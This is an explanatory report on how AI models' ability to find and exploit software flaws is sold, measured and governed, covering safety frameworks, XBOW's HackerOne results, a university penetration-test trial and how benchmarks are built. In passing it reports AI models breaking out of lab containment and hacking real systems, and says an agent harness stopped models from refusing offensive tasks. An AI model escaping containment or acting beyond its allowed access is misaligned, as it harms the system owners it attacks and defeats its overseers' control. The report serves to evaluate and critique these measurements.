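# Commercial demand for AI security tools and the measurement of offensive cyber capability

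## How software flaws are found, traded and tracked as an AI risk

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not allow. Finding these flaws used to take skilled people weeks, and a market developed for the work: companies pay specialists to attack their own systems, pay outsiders who report flaws, and buy products that search code. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of this work, and their developers sell them for it. The same developers list the ability to attack computers among their models' dangers, alongside help with biological weapons, and test for that ability before release.

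The ability to find software flaws therefore appears in both sales material and risk assessments, often with the same tests as evidence. It is unclear whether commercial use has made measurements of this ability more or less trustworthy.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose 3,000 dental clinics run the same booking program. When a patient logs in and opens an appointment, the page's web address ends in the appointment's number, say 5117. The program checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the appointment belongs to them, so anyone with an account can change the number to 5118 and read another patient's record.

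The missing check is the vulnerability, and by itself it harms nobody. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to cause harm or gain control, such as a short script that counts through the numbers and copies every record. Exploiting a more serious flaw may let the attacker run commands on the target machine.

Until the program's maker learns of the missing check, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A criminal who finds it first can use it quietly or sell it. An independent researcher can report it to the maker and earn some money if the maker runs a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports). The maker then reproduces the problem, adds the check, releases a corrected version, called the patch, and publishes a notice.

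The notice goes into a public register called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each disclosed flaw its own identifier. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses this register to study who finds flaws and what happens to the flaws afterwards. An entry lists the publication date, the affected vendors, and the flaw's severity and type, and it usually names the finder. Other catalogues record the flaws that attackers have used. About 7,200 outside people and teams were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024.

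Once the maker has disclosed or fixed the flaw, it becomes an n-day. Attackers learn from the notice where to look, and clinics that have not installed the patch are still exposed. According to earlier research that Mosk cites, attacks on a flaw can rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Suppose a clinic orders a penetration test, an authorised attack on its own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, and the tester finds that it still runs the old version. The flaw was already public, since the register has listed it for months, but learning that its own systems are exposed is well worth paying for.

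The number of zero-days depends on how the term is defined. Mosk counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers were already exploiting it when it was disclosed. AI developers generally use the word for any flaw that a model found before the software's maker knew of it, whether or not attackers ever exploited it. A model could therefore find a hundred zero-days by the developers' definition without any of them meeting Mosk's.

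### Why defenders and attackers need the same skill

A researcher's report to the maker of a booking program would contain the same facts as a burglar's notes on it, namely where a check is missing and how to reach that point. Both would also find the flaw in the same way. Mosk describes an AI model reading through a program, guessing at likely weak points, testing each guess, and writing up those that hold, along with a working exploit. None of these steps depends on what the person asking intends to do with the report.

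It is hard for an AI developer to allow flaw-finding while blocking exploit-writing, because defenders need exploits too. A software maker with two hundred suspected flaws needs to know which ones are real, and a working exploit is the most convincing proof. It also shows how bad the flaw is, which determines what to fix first. Penetration testers also need exploits because their customers want to know what an intruder could reach after breaking in.

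An attacker can manage with one usable flaw, while a defender wants to find as many as possible, then has to write patches that do not break the program and persuade thousands of clinics to install them. A model that gets better at exploits but not at patches helps both sides, though probably not by the same amount.

It also matters who gets the skill first. Mosk treats security as a contest in which finding a flaw is valuable only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Attackers do not exploit most flaws quickly, if ever. Among the large American technology firms in the study, they exploited about 1.4% of disclosed flaws within a month, measured before those firms received early access to a powerful Anthropic model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of the harm prevented, or of the harm that the same model could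 enable in other hands. When attackers do exploit a zero-day, it stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects the attack, according to other research that Mosk cites. The mean is higher because some flaws stay open much longer than the typical one.

### How AI developers track the skill as a danger

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published policies on catastrophic risk, usually called safety frameworks. Many of these policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill, set in advance, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. The safeguards are training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening its inputs and outputs with classifiers, and monitoring users. Setting the thresholds early is supposed to stop a company from deciding what counts as dangerous only after it has a product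 to sell.

Cyber attack is one of the usual risk categories in frontier AI frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, publishes a series of reports on putting these frameworks into practice. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the first in the series to focus on a single risk. The three best-known developers nonetheless handle cyber risk in quite different ways.

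OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two capability levels. According to its post about planned cyber safeguards, a model counts as "High" if it can either develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The formal definition puts more weight on scale. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* paraphrases it as a model that could help scale up operations by automating them from end to end, or could automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws.

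The level above is "Critical", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. ("Hardened" means that the owners have deliberately strengthened a system against attack.) The second is that the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Flaws in the dental booking program would not count towards either condition, since it is neither hardened nor critical. A model that finds many flaws of that kind could therefore be a very good product and still be some distance from Critical.

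Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it rated later models High too, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, it designated Astra as its first Critical model.

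Neither Critical condition specifies a test, a passing score or a number for "many," and experts could disagree about which systems are hardened. Test results can inform the decision, but someone at OpenAI still has to judge whether they meet either condition.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses thresholds called critical capability levels, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, includes one for cyber. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI's conditions, which describe what a model can do, this threshold describes how much more damage people would do with the model. That damage also depends on how many attackers there are, how skilled they already are, and how fast defenders respond, none of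 which hacking tests measure.

Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. An alert leads to a closer assessment. If Google then concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This could be a sensible correction to a test that was too easy or a way to avoid ever finding that a model has reached the critical level, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

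For a model at the cyber level, Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of the weights, the files that contain what the model has learned. State-backed attackers might want those files, but Google expects automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, so it does not think stricter security would justify the harm to innovation.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the exception because its main safety policy has no threshold for cyber attack. Version 3.4 of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework,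 which it published to comply with a California law, SB 53, and which sorts models into tiers of capability. Anthropic restricts some models largely because of the danger of cyber attack, but readers cannot check those decisions against a threshold set in advance in the main policy.

Test results reach the public mostly through system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is typical of the company's recent ones. It reports cyber evaluations under their own heading, separate from those that belong to the scaling policy. Opus 5.5 matched or beat two earlier Claude models on every cyber test in the card, and Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. The company still chose a wider safety margin for now against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get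 around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it argues whether the benefits of its models justify their overall risks, but the minimum list of threats for those reports is the same four, again without cyber.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) suggests that outsiders can do little with such documents. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. The review assessed written commitments rather than what companies do, and its exact scores are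 dated because it came out before the 2026 versions of the Google and Anthropic policies. Its criticism of the wording is less dated, since Google's cyber level still depends on the word "severe".

### From a buyer's wish to a restricted product

A bank that wants someone to find the flaws in its software cannot tell how good an AI model is at this by talking to it, so it looks for evidence. The developer provides some by running the model on hacking tasks and counting successes. It publishes the score on a launch page to attract buyers, and its staff also use the score to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and what safeguards it needs. Their decision determines what the bank can buy. This may be a public version that refuses some security work or, through a trusted-access programme for vetted organisations, a version with fewer cyber safeguards.

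Anthropic's releases in 2026 followed this course closely. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In the same announcement, Anthropic warned that Fable's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards, and advertised Mythos as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. Anthropic later gave customers another way to use Mythos. A later version, Mythos 5.1, powers Claude Security, a product open to all Claude Enterprise customers, though only vetted users can access the model directly. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) was inviting organisations to apply for Mythos through an expanded verification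 programme.

Arguably, this arrangement made risk assessment stronger. False reports waste customers' time and money, so customers push sellers towards realistic tests with results that someone can check. A high cyber score also brings a developer customers as well as restrictions, whereas a high score on biological weapons brings little besides restrictions, which is a reason not to try very hard to get one. The developer therefore has a motive to put real effort into drawing out a model's best cyber performance, known as elicitation, and a risk assessment can miss a real danger when elicitation is poor.

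The rival reading is that marketing now passes as risk reporting. The developer picks the tests, runs many of them itself, and gains from a high score whether it appears in marketing material or a risk report. When a developer warns that a model is too dangerous for general release, buyers also learn that it is very good. Over time, developers may favour tests that impress customers, such as counting the flaws a model finds in ordinary code, over tests of the abilities described in the risk thresholds, such as attacking a hardened target unaided. A sceptic would also point to evidence of how often the safeguards fail, which is part of a risk assessment but makes poor advertising.

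People on both sides can agree that the tests serve both commercial and safety purposes, but they disagree about which errors result. If the commercial motive mainly protects against underestimating models, some exaggeration may be acceptable, since a developer that overstates a danger will at worst restrict a model more than it needed to. That defence fails if exaggerated scores reduce trust in real warnings, or if attention to capability displaces the testing of safeguards. Commercial demand may also have improved the measurement of what models can do without improving the measurement of what their safeguards prevent.

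## What security buyers pay for and how sellers prove it

Many banks hire people to look for flaws in their security, but this is expensive and slow. XBOW (2025), a Seattle start-up that sells automated penetration tests, says a traditional test often costs $10,000 to $35,000 or more and can take 35 to 100 days from scheduling to final report. XBOW has an incentive to make traditional tests look expensive because it wants to replace them, but SiliconANGLE's *Automated vulnerability detection startup Xbow nabs $120M* (2026) also describes them as expensive and often weeks long.

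Companies therefore test rarely, usually once the software is finished. If the bank orders a test in January and rewrites its payments page in March, the new page goes untested until the bank orders another test. That gap matters more as programmers release code faster. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing*, describes security teams under pressure to cover more applications with limited resources. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its own security product, saying that AI agents have sped up programming and that security review is increasingly the bottleneck. OpenAI sells one of those agents, Codex, and so helped create the shortage of security review that its new product addresses.

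Automated scanners are much older than language models, but they raise many false alarms. Suppose a scanner flags 200 possible flaws in the bank's code and 10 are real. The staff have to check all 200, and after a few rounds they may stop reading the reports. Volunteers who maintain open-source software similarly told OpenAI that they had plenty of vulnerability reports but too many were poor.

Some buyers mainly want a penetration test report to help them pass a security audit such as SOC 2, which business customers often require of software suppliers. XBOW and its competitor Aikido both advertise reports that are ready for auditors. A company that only needs to satisfy an auditor may not care much how hard the tester tried, so this part of the market probably does little to improve the evidence of what these tools can do.

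Buyers who care about finding flaws can't easily tell how many a test has missed. If a tool reports three flaws in a bank's software, the software may have three or thirty. The bank could find out only by paying for a better test, and then it would have the same doubt about that one. Aikido's standard test costs $4,000, and the buyer pays nothing if it produces no validated finding. This guarantee does not help much if the tool finds one trivial flaw and misses a way into the customer database.

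So sellers look for evidence that a stranger can check, ideally a comparison with human hackers whose skill buyers already trust.

### XBOW's 104 problems

XBOW is a useful case because it published successive attempts at such evidence. In July 2024, it announced that its system had solved 75% of 543 web-security exercises from training companies such as PortSwigger and PentesterLab (XBOW, 2024). But the exercises were well known. In *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, an interview published by the investor Sequoia Capital, the founder describes the suspicion that the answers were probably in the training data and the model was repeating them, a problem researchers call contamination.

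XBOW had penetration-testing firms write 104 new problems. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle that a contestant solves by retrieving a hidden string, so a computer can mark it. XBOW then hired five professional testers, from a junior to a principal with over 20 years' experience, and gave them 40 hours. The principal, Federico Muttis, solved 85% of the problems. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The next best person solved 59%. Between them, the five testers solved 91 problems (87.5%), compared with the system's 88.

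XBOW's system beat everyone on the easy and medium problems, but Muttis did better on the hardest ones. XBOW says that most real-world flaws resemble the easier problems, which is plausible, but the claim also favors its own product.

The new problems addressed the worry about contamination well, at least until other people could study them. The rest of the comparison is less rigorous. XBOW commissioned the problems, picked the testers and ran the contest. It also set the forty-hour limit, and people tend to use the time they have, so the testers may not have needed all of it. More importantly for a buyer, every problem contained a flaw, and wrong guesses weren't penalized. A system could do very well on this test and still give its customers too many false alarms, which was the original complaint about scanners.

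Rival sellers now test their tools on the same problems. Shannon's *Benchmark results* reports that its tool solved 100 of the 104, but the tool could read the programs' source code, which XBOW's system and the human testers could not. According to *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN* by Penetrify, another competitor, XBOW has said that the industry has largely solved the set.

XBOW has kept using the 2024 result, and not only to sell tests. In March 2026, it cited the result in reply to a report on AI progress, arguing that agents were more advanced at hacking than the report indicated (XBOW, 2026). By then it was calling the 104 puzzles a "40-hour manual assessment", which sounds more like work for a customer.

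### First place on HackerOne

XBOW next searched open-source programs for zero-days, this time with access to the source code. Outsiders asked how the tool would do against live systems whose code it could not see. To find out, XBOW entered it on HackerOne, where companies run bug bounties and a public leaderboard ranks the people who report flaws.

This was better evidence than the 104 problems in one important way, because the owner of each system decided whether a report was valid. XBOW had to limit false alarms, so it built "validators" to confirm each suspected flaw before reporting it. For one common type of web flaw, an automated browser visits the page and checks whether the test code ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor there who works on XBOW, on the reasons "not to trust language models when they tell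 you there's a vulnerability". He credits XBOW's success to fixed checks that give the same answer every time. But XBOW's own account, *The Road to Top 1*, describes some validators as programs of this kind and others as using a language model.

"Fully autonomous" is a fair description of how XBOW's system found flaws, but less so of the whole operation. Staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. They also helped to interpret each bounty programme's rules, though not always successfully, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

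In June 2025, XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, added in August that it had come first worldwide for the second quarter. (XBOW's later press release moves the worldwide first place to June, probably by running the two together.)

XBOW said that it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and it published what had become of them:

| Outcome | Reports |
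|---|---|
| Resolved by the owner | 130 |
| Triaged: acknowledged but not resolved | 303 |
| New or pending | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative: noted, no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

These add up to 1,044. Owners had decided on 886 of them and accepted 433, or 49%, while the other 158 still awaited a decision. Counting duplicates, which are usually real flaws that somebody else reported first, raises the share to 72%. Both figures are respectable for an automated system attacking other organisations' software, but they are inconsistent with XBOW's statement, in the same post, that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". NYU gives a total of 285 vulnerabilities, which matches none of XBOW's categories, so the company's itemised list is the better source.

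XBOW said that owners had rated the severity of its reports from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Those 885 reports are more than twice as many as owners had ever accepted, so most of them were duplicates, rejected or still undecided. The ratings therefore don't show that XBOW found 54 confirmed critical flaws.

Sceptics had a more basic complaint about what the ranking measured. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that XBOW topped HackerOne in reputation and never claimed to top it in earnings. Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, confirms the reputation ranking in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*. Hunters earn reputation points for both the number and the complexity of the flaws they report, so many modest reports can outscore a few brilliant ones. In CyberScoop's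 *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*, Prins compares XBOW to hunters who make a living from lots of small bugs. He gives it a score of around 17, apparently on HackerOne's scale of 1 to 50 for the severity and reach of each flaw.

Many of the reports also went to vulnerability disclosure programmes, which pay nothing. XBOW says that these programmes accounted for most of the 303 triaged reports, which is at least 152 of the 433 accepted reports, or 35%. The true share could be much higher because XBOW did not say how many of the 130 resolved reports earned money. Hunters who live on bounties have little reason to search these programmes' systems, so XBOW probably faced weaker competition and found easier flaws there.

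The evidence supports something closer to a tool that can search continuously for ordinary flaws and find them fairly accurately than to the best hacker in America, as the headline suggested. That may be the right product for a company with hundreds of neglected web applications. But the ability to find ordinary flaws is much weaker evidence of danger as OpenAI defines it, because OpenAI's top threshold concerns hardened, critical systems.

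A later success is more relevant to that threshold. In 2026, a human researcher working with AI agents at XBOW combined three flaws into an attack on Google's Chrome browser, which is among the most carefully defended programs in the world. Google paid $250,000, its first reward of the year for a complete chain of that kind. But it is unclear how much of the work the researcher did, so the result is hard to credit to the AI agents.

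HackerOne has since changed its leaderboard to rank individual researchers separately from what its *Hacking in the Age of AI* calls AI-powered collectives. Before that change, Waisman had said in the August post that the question of whether an AI could match human hackers was answered, and that XBOW would concentrate on customers and use HackerOne only for feedback and for trying out experimental features. This was sensible for the business, but it means that the public record available to buyers covers only a few months of 2025, and the product has changed a good deal since then.

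### Funding and prices in 2026

XBOW closed a $75 million funding round in the same month that it topped the US ranking. In March 2026, XBOW (2026) announced another $120 million at a valuation above $1 billion. A $35 million extension in May brought the total to more than $270 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*.

Horizon3, whose product continuously attacks its customers' own networks, is a larger company than XBOW. It raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2 billion, three times its valuation a year earlier, according to *Horizon3 hits $2bn for AI that hacks your own network* (Dina, 2026). The Amsterdam firm Hadrian raised $40 million in October, bringing its total to $65 million, according to *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform* (Townsend, 2026).

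Companies that built their business on human hackers now sell AI testing too. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) covers an AI product from Bugcrowd, a bug-bounty company. Cobalt's automated service, launched the same month, can return findings within 24 hours. On every job, experienced testers still review the plan and make sure the AI attacks only what the customer has agreed to.

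Prices have fallen far below XBOW's figures for human tests. XBOW's on-demand test started at $4,000 in November 2025, with results in five business days. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $50 per task-hour, adding up the working time of all AI tasks running in parallel. A four-hour test of an online shop might use 24 task-hours and cost $1,200. Amazon's most expensive worked example, a test of a complex business service, costs $1,563. That price excludes the time the customer's staff spend reading the findings and fixing the problems, which may well cost more than the test.

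XBOW seems to have dropped its $4,000 entry price. *XBOW pricing*, a page by its competitor CodeAnt AI, says that XBOW's site now gives prices only on request. The only public list price for its current credit system is $50,000 for a twelve-month package on Amazon's marketplace. This suggests a move from single tests towards continuous testing, as one would expect from the complaint about yearly snapshots.

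Amazon also sells a service that finds and fixes flaws in code. Amazon chooses among several advanced cyber models for the service, so customers don't have to compare them. When buyers purchase AI this way, the people reading model developers' test scores may be specialists at a cloud company, who are harder to impress with a headline score than the bank is.

### Ten professionals on a university network

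Buyers would most like to know whether an AI does as well as a person given the same network and the same hours, but none of the sellers' evidence shows this. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They recruited ten professionals, paid each $2,000, and had them attack a large university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Each professional had a student's level of access and up to 10 hours of active work.

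The AI entrants received the same virtual machine to work from. The researchers entered six existing agents and ARTEMIS, their own harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises and assigns jobs to worker models, up to eight at once in these trials, and a separate module checks findings before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the workers and a mixture of models from three companies as supervisor.

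The researchers scored each valid finding by adding its technical complexity to a severity weight, which ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Complexity was the sum of a detection score, for how hard the flaw was to spot, and an exploit score, for how hard it was to exploit. Entrants who confirmed a flaw but did not exploit it received the detection score minus a fifth of the exploit score. A flaw with a detection score of 4 and an exploit score of 5 therefore earned 9 points for complexity if exploited and 3 if only confirmed.

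| Place of 15 | Entrant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human tester | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human tester | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

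The better version of ARTEMIS would still have placed second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its rank does not depend much on the scoring formula. Its weakness was accuracy. Two of its eleven findings were wrong, while eight of the ten people submitted only valid ones. In one typical error, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

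ARTEMIS also missed some flaws because it had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw that involved operating a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS reached the page, reported some minor misconfigurations, and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that none of the ten people could exploit, because their modern browsers refused to open its outdated page.

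In the paper's summary, Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS came second and that some versions cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but these results come from different versions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional. The $18 version came seventh, and 45% of its findings were invalid. Both hourly costs cover only the fees for using the models. During the trials, a researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a company running an AI agent on its own network would probably want someone to do that too.

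The choice of harness made a much larger difference on the live network than on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the exercises in the ARTEMIS harness and 45.9% in the simpler CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Anyone relying on Cybench alone would have thought the two harnesses equally good.

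The harness also affected whether the models refused. Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task outright, but ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and had no refusals. Buyers will be pleased that the choice of harness can prevent refusals, but this should concern safety teams.

The test was easier than a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so we can learn little about stealth from the results. Entrants had ten hours for a job that usually takes one to two weeks, which may have disadvantaged the people more than the AIs. There were too few entrants for meaningful statistical tests. The researchers also built the AI that did best, and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI helped fund their work. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. Even so, this is stronger evidence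 than anything on a seller's page, because people and AIs were tested on the same live network and no seller had a marketing reason to play down false findings.

### The AI developers' own products

Start-ups like XBOW build on models trained by companies that now sell their own security tools. OpenAI announced Aardvark in October 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026, when it opened the product to paying ChatGPT customers.

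OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that works in four stages. It first reads all of a customer's code and writes a threat model, a description of what the program is meant to protect and where an attacker might start. It then examines each commit (a saved change to the code), along with the older history. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy of the software. Finally, it proposes a patch for a person to review. Codex Security does the same work in three stages, and customers can now correct the threat model.

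OpenAI's evidence for Aardvark was that the agent found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects. A customer also needs to know the number of false alarms, because an agent that flagged every line of code would find every flaw.

OpenAI tested Codex Security on customers' own code. In 30 days of the beta test, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or roughly one finding per hundred commits. OpenAI presents the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the tool does not waste reviewers' time, but it could equally be a sign that the tool misses flaws. OpenAI does not say how many of the 11,353 findings customers confirmed, which would settle the matter.

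The announcement says that false alarms fell by more than 50% during the beta and that exaggerated severity ratings fell by more than 90%, but it doesn't give the starting rates. If the false-alarm rate started at 80%, halving it would still leave 40%, while a starting rate of 10% would fall to an excellent 5%. The firmest figure in the announcement is a small one, the fourteen flaws in open-source software listed in the public CVE register, because outsiders can look them up.

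Anthropic had launched Claude Code Security a few weeks earlier, in February 2026. The Hacker News describes it as a tool that scans a codebase for flaws and suggests patches, so the two companies were offering much the same product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026) noted that OpenAI's product could take business from older security firms. These tools could also put the developers in competition with their own customers, such as start-ups that pay to use a model to find flaws.

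Google's agent, CodeMender, finds and fixes flaws in large codebases. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a small, cheap model trained for this work. CodeMender can call the model several times on the same code and merge the answers into one report. Google limited the model to governments and trusted partners, and sold other customers CodeMender's basic functions with its ordinary models.

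Some of Google's evidence is better than its competitors'. In a test on Chrome's code, Google used unpublished flaws, so no model could have memorised them. In another test, on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Google's new model found 55 distinct confirmed flaws in a fixed number of attempts, while its ordinary model found 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. But Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model, and Google left newer competing models out of the test on unpublished flaws because their safeguards made them refuse the task. Such a comparison can make the seller of a less restricted model look further ahead than it is.

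Google followed up in September with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, again for vetted users. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says the company put fixing flaws ahead of exploiting them. Google's Chrome team got 2.6 times as many correct patches from the new model as from the best commercial alternatives. On an outside test of patching, the model scored 47.2%, just behind a leading competitor at 47.8%, but at a much lower cost. Measuring patches is welcome because defenders need them and attackers do not. But Google has also advertised exploitation. In the July post, Popa and Flynn reported that the earlier model had written a completely reliable exploit for one of Google's own services.

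The new model shares its core with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google sells to everyone. In the September announcement, Google also says that several innovations drove the core's gains in coding and reasoning, "including rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity". Zeeb (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, reports that the score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 65.3% to 73.7% between one Flash model and the next. Google did not publish a version trained without the cybersecurity material, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from it.

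The claim is still believable. Finding a flaw means following data through a large program and working out where its author's assumptions fail, and much of good debugging is the same work. Security also gives a clear training signal, because an exploit either works or does not.

If Google is right, a model that isn't taught about hacking will be worse at programming. Programming is a far bigger market than security, so a developer would have a reason to teach its models about hacking even if it never sells a security product. A company worried about cyber attacks would be more tempted to train the skill and restrict its use afterwards.

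### Whether defence requires AI that can attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that developers should deliberately teach agents this skill. They start from the economics of crime. Tailored attacks used to take an expert weeks or months, so criminals saved them for rich targets, and small organisations were fairly safe from them. An AI agent can try thousands of small targets at little extra cost, so a criminal can make money even if the agent fails 99 times in 100.

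Zhuo and colleagues then argue that developers' safeguards will not stop these attacks. Refusals and filters work only while the developer controls the model, and criminals can download an openly available one and train the refusals away. Defenders therefore need to know what attacks will look like, and the paper argues that a list of flaws does not show which ones an attacker could use or how an attack would unfold. Zhuo and colleagues want developers to train agents on the whole course of an attack, keep those agents in closed and audited practice networks, and use what they learn to build purely defensive agents for everyone else.

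Commercial experience supports part of this. XBOW's validators and OpenAI's isolated test copies both use attacks to check warnings, and the companies built them because customers were tired of unproven ones.

The proposal is weakest on containment. Zhuo and colleagues dismiss access controls on existing models partly because restricted models can leak or be reproduced by others. But their own plan needs effective access controls for agents deliberately made more dangerous. They admit that limiting the skill to responsible researchers would be a significant challenge, and suggest tighter control of who can use it.

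They could reply that a leak would matter little, since attackers will soon have similar agents of their own. The strength of this reply depends on how far behind the attackers are. If criminals are a month behind, defenders lose little by building the agent first, but if the gap is two years, a leak would expose dental clinics and other organizations that are slow to patch to two years of attacks that criminals could not otherwise have launched.

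Closed practice networks also suit the market badly. A purely defensive agent could scan source code and propose patches, but a customer who orders a penetration test is paying for an attack on its own live systems. XBOW and Horizon3 sell these attacks, so their agents cannot stay in a sealed laboratory. The laboratories have not been reliably sealed either. Dina notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out and hacked real systems in the same week that Horizon3 announced its $250 million.

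## How tests of hacking skill are built and scored

The university trial needed ten paid professionals, a cooperative IT department and a researcher watching every agent. Repeating that for each new model would be impractical, so most tests use flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. These tests involve real software, the flaw is known, and a computer can mark hundreds of attempts.

Earlier tests used capture-the-flag exercises, and the best-known set, Cybench, had 40 of them. Zhang, Ji and colleagues note in *BountyBench* (2025) that Cybench was the only open-source cyber test the American and British AI safety institutes used when they examined a Claude model before its release in 2024. But whoever writes such an exercise knows it has a solution and usually keeps the program small, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a browser with millions of lines of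 code. *CVE-Bench* (2025) also had 40 tasks, but took them from an American government database of real flaws. All were in web applications and had severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Later sets could be far larger because their builders automated much of the work.

### How a fixed flaw becomes a test item

Suppose a free image viewer had a flaw in 2021 that let a malformed picture make it write to memory it should not touch. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds random, odd inputs to open-source programs, kept the picture that exposed the flaw, and the maintainers then fixed the viewer. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a record like this into a test.

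The researchers first open the saved picture in different versions of the viewer to find the change that made it harmless. The version just before that change becomes the test item. They rebuild that version and the fixed one with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program and prints a report when the program misuses memory. The picture must set off the sanitizer in the old version but not in the fixed one. If both conditions hold, the researchers put the old version in a sealed container with a programmer's usual tools, hide the picture and the fix, and let the agent start.

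The agent's own input then goes through a similar check, so scoring doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it found. *SEC-bench* (2025) also uses the sanitizer to judge repairs, and accepts a patch if the sanitizer's report no longer appears.

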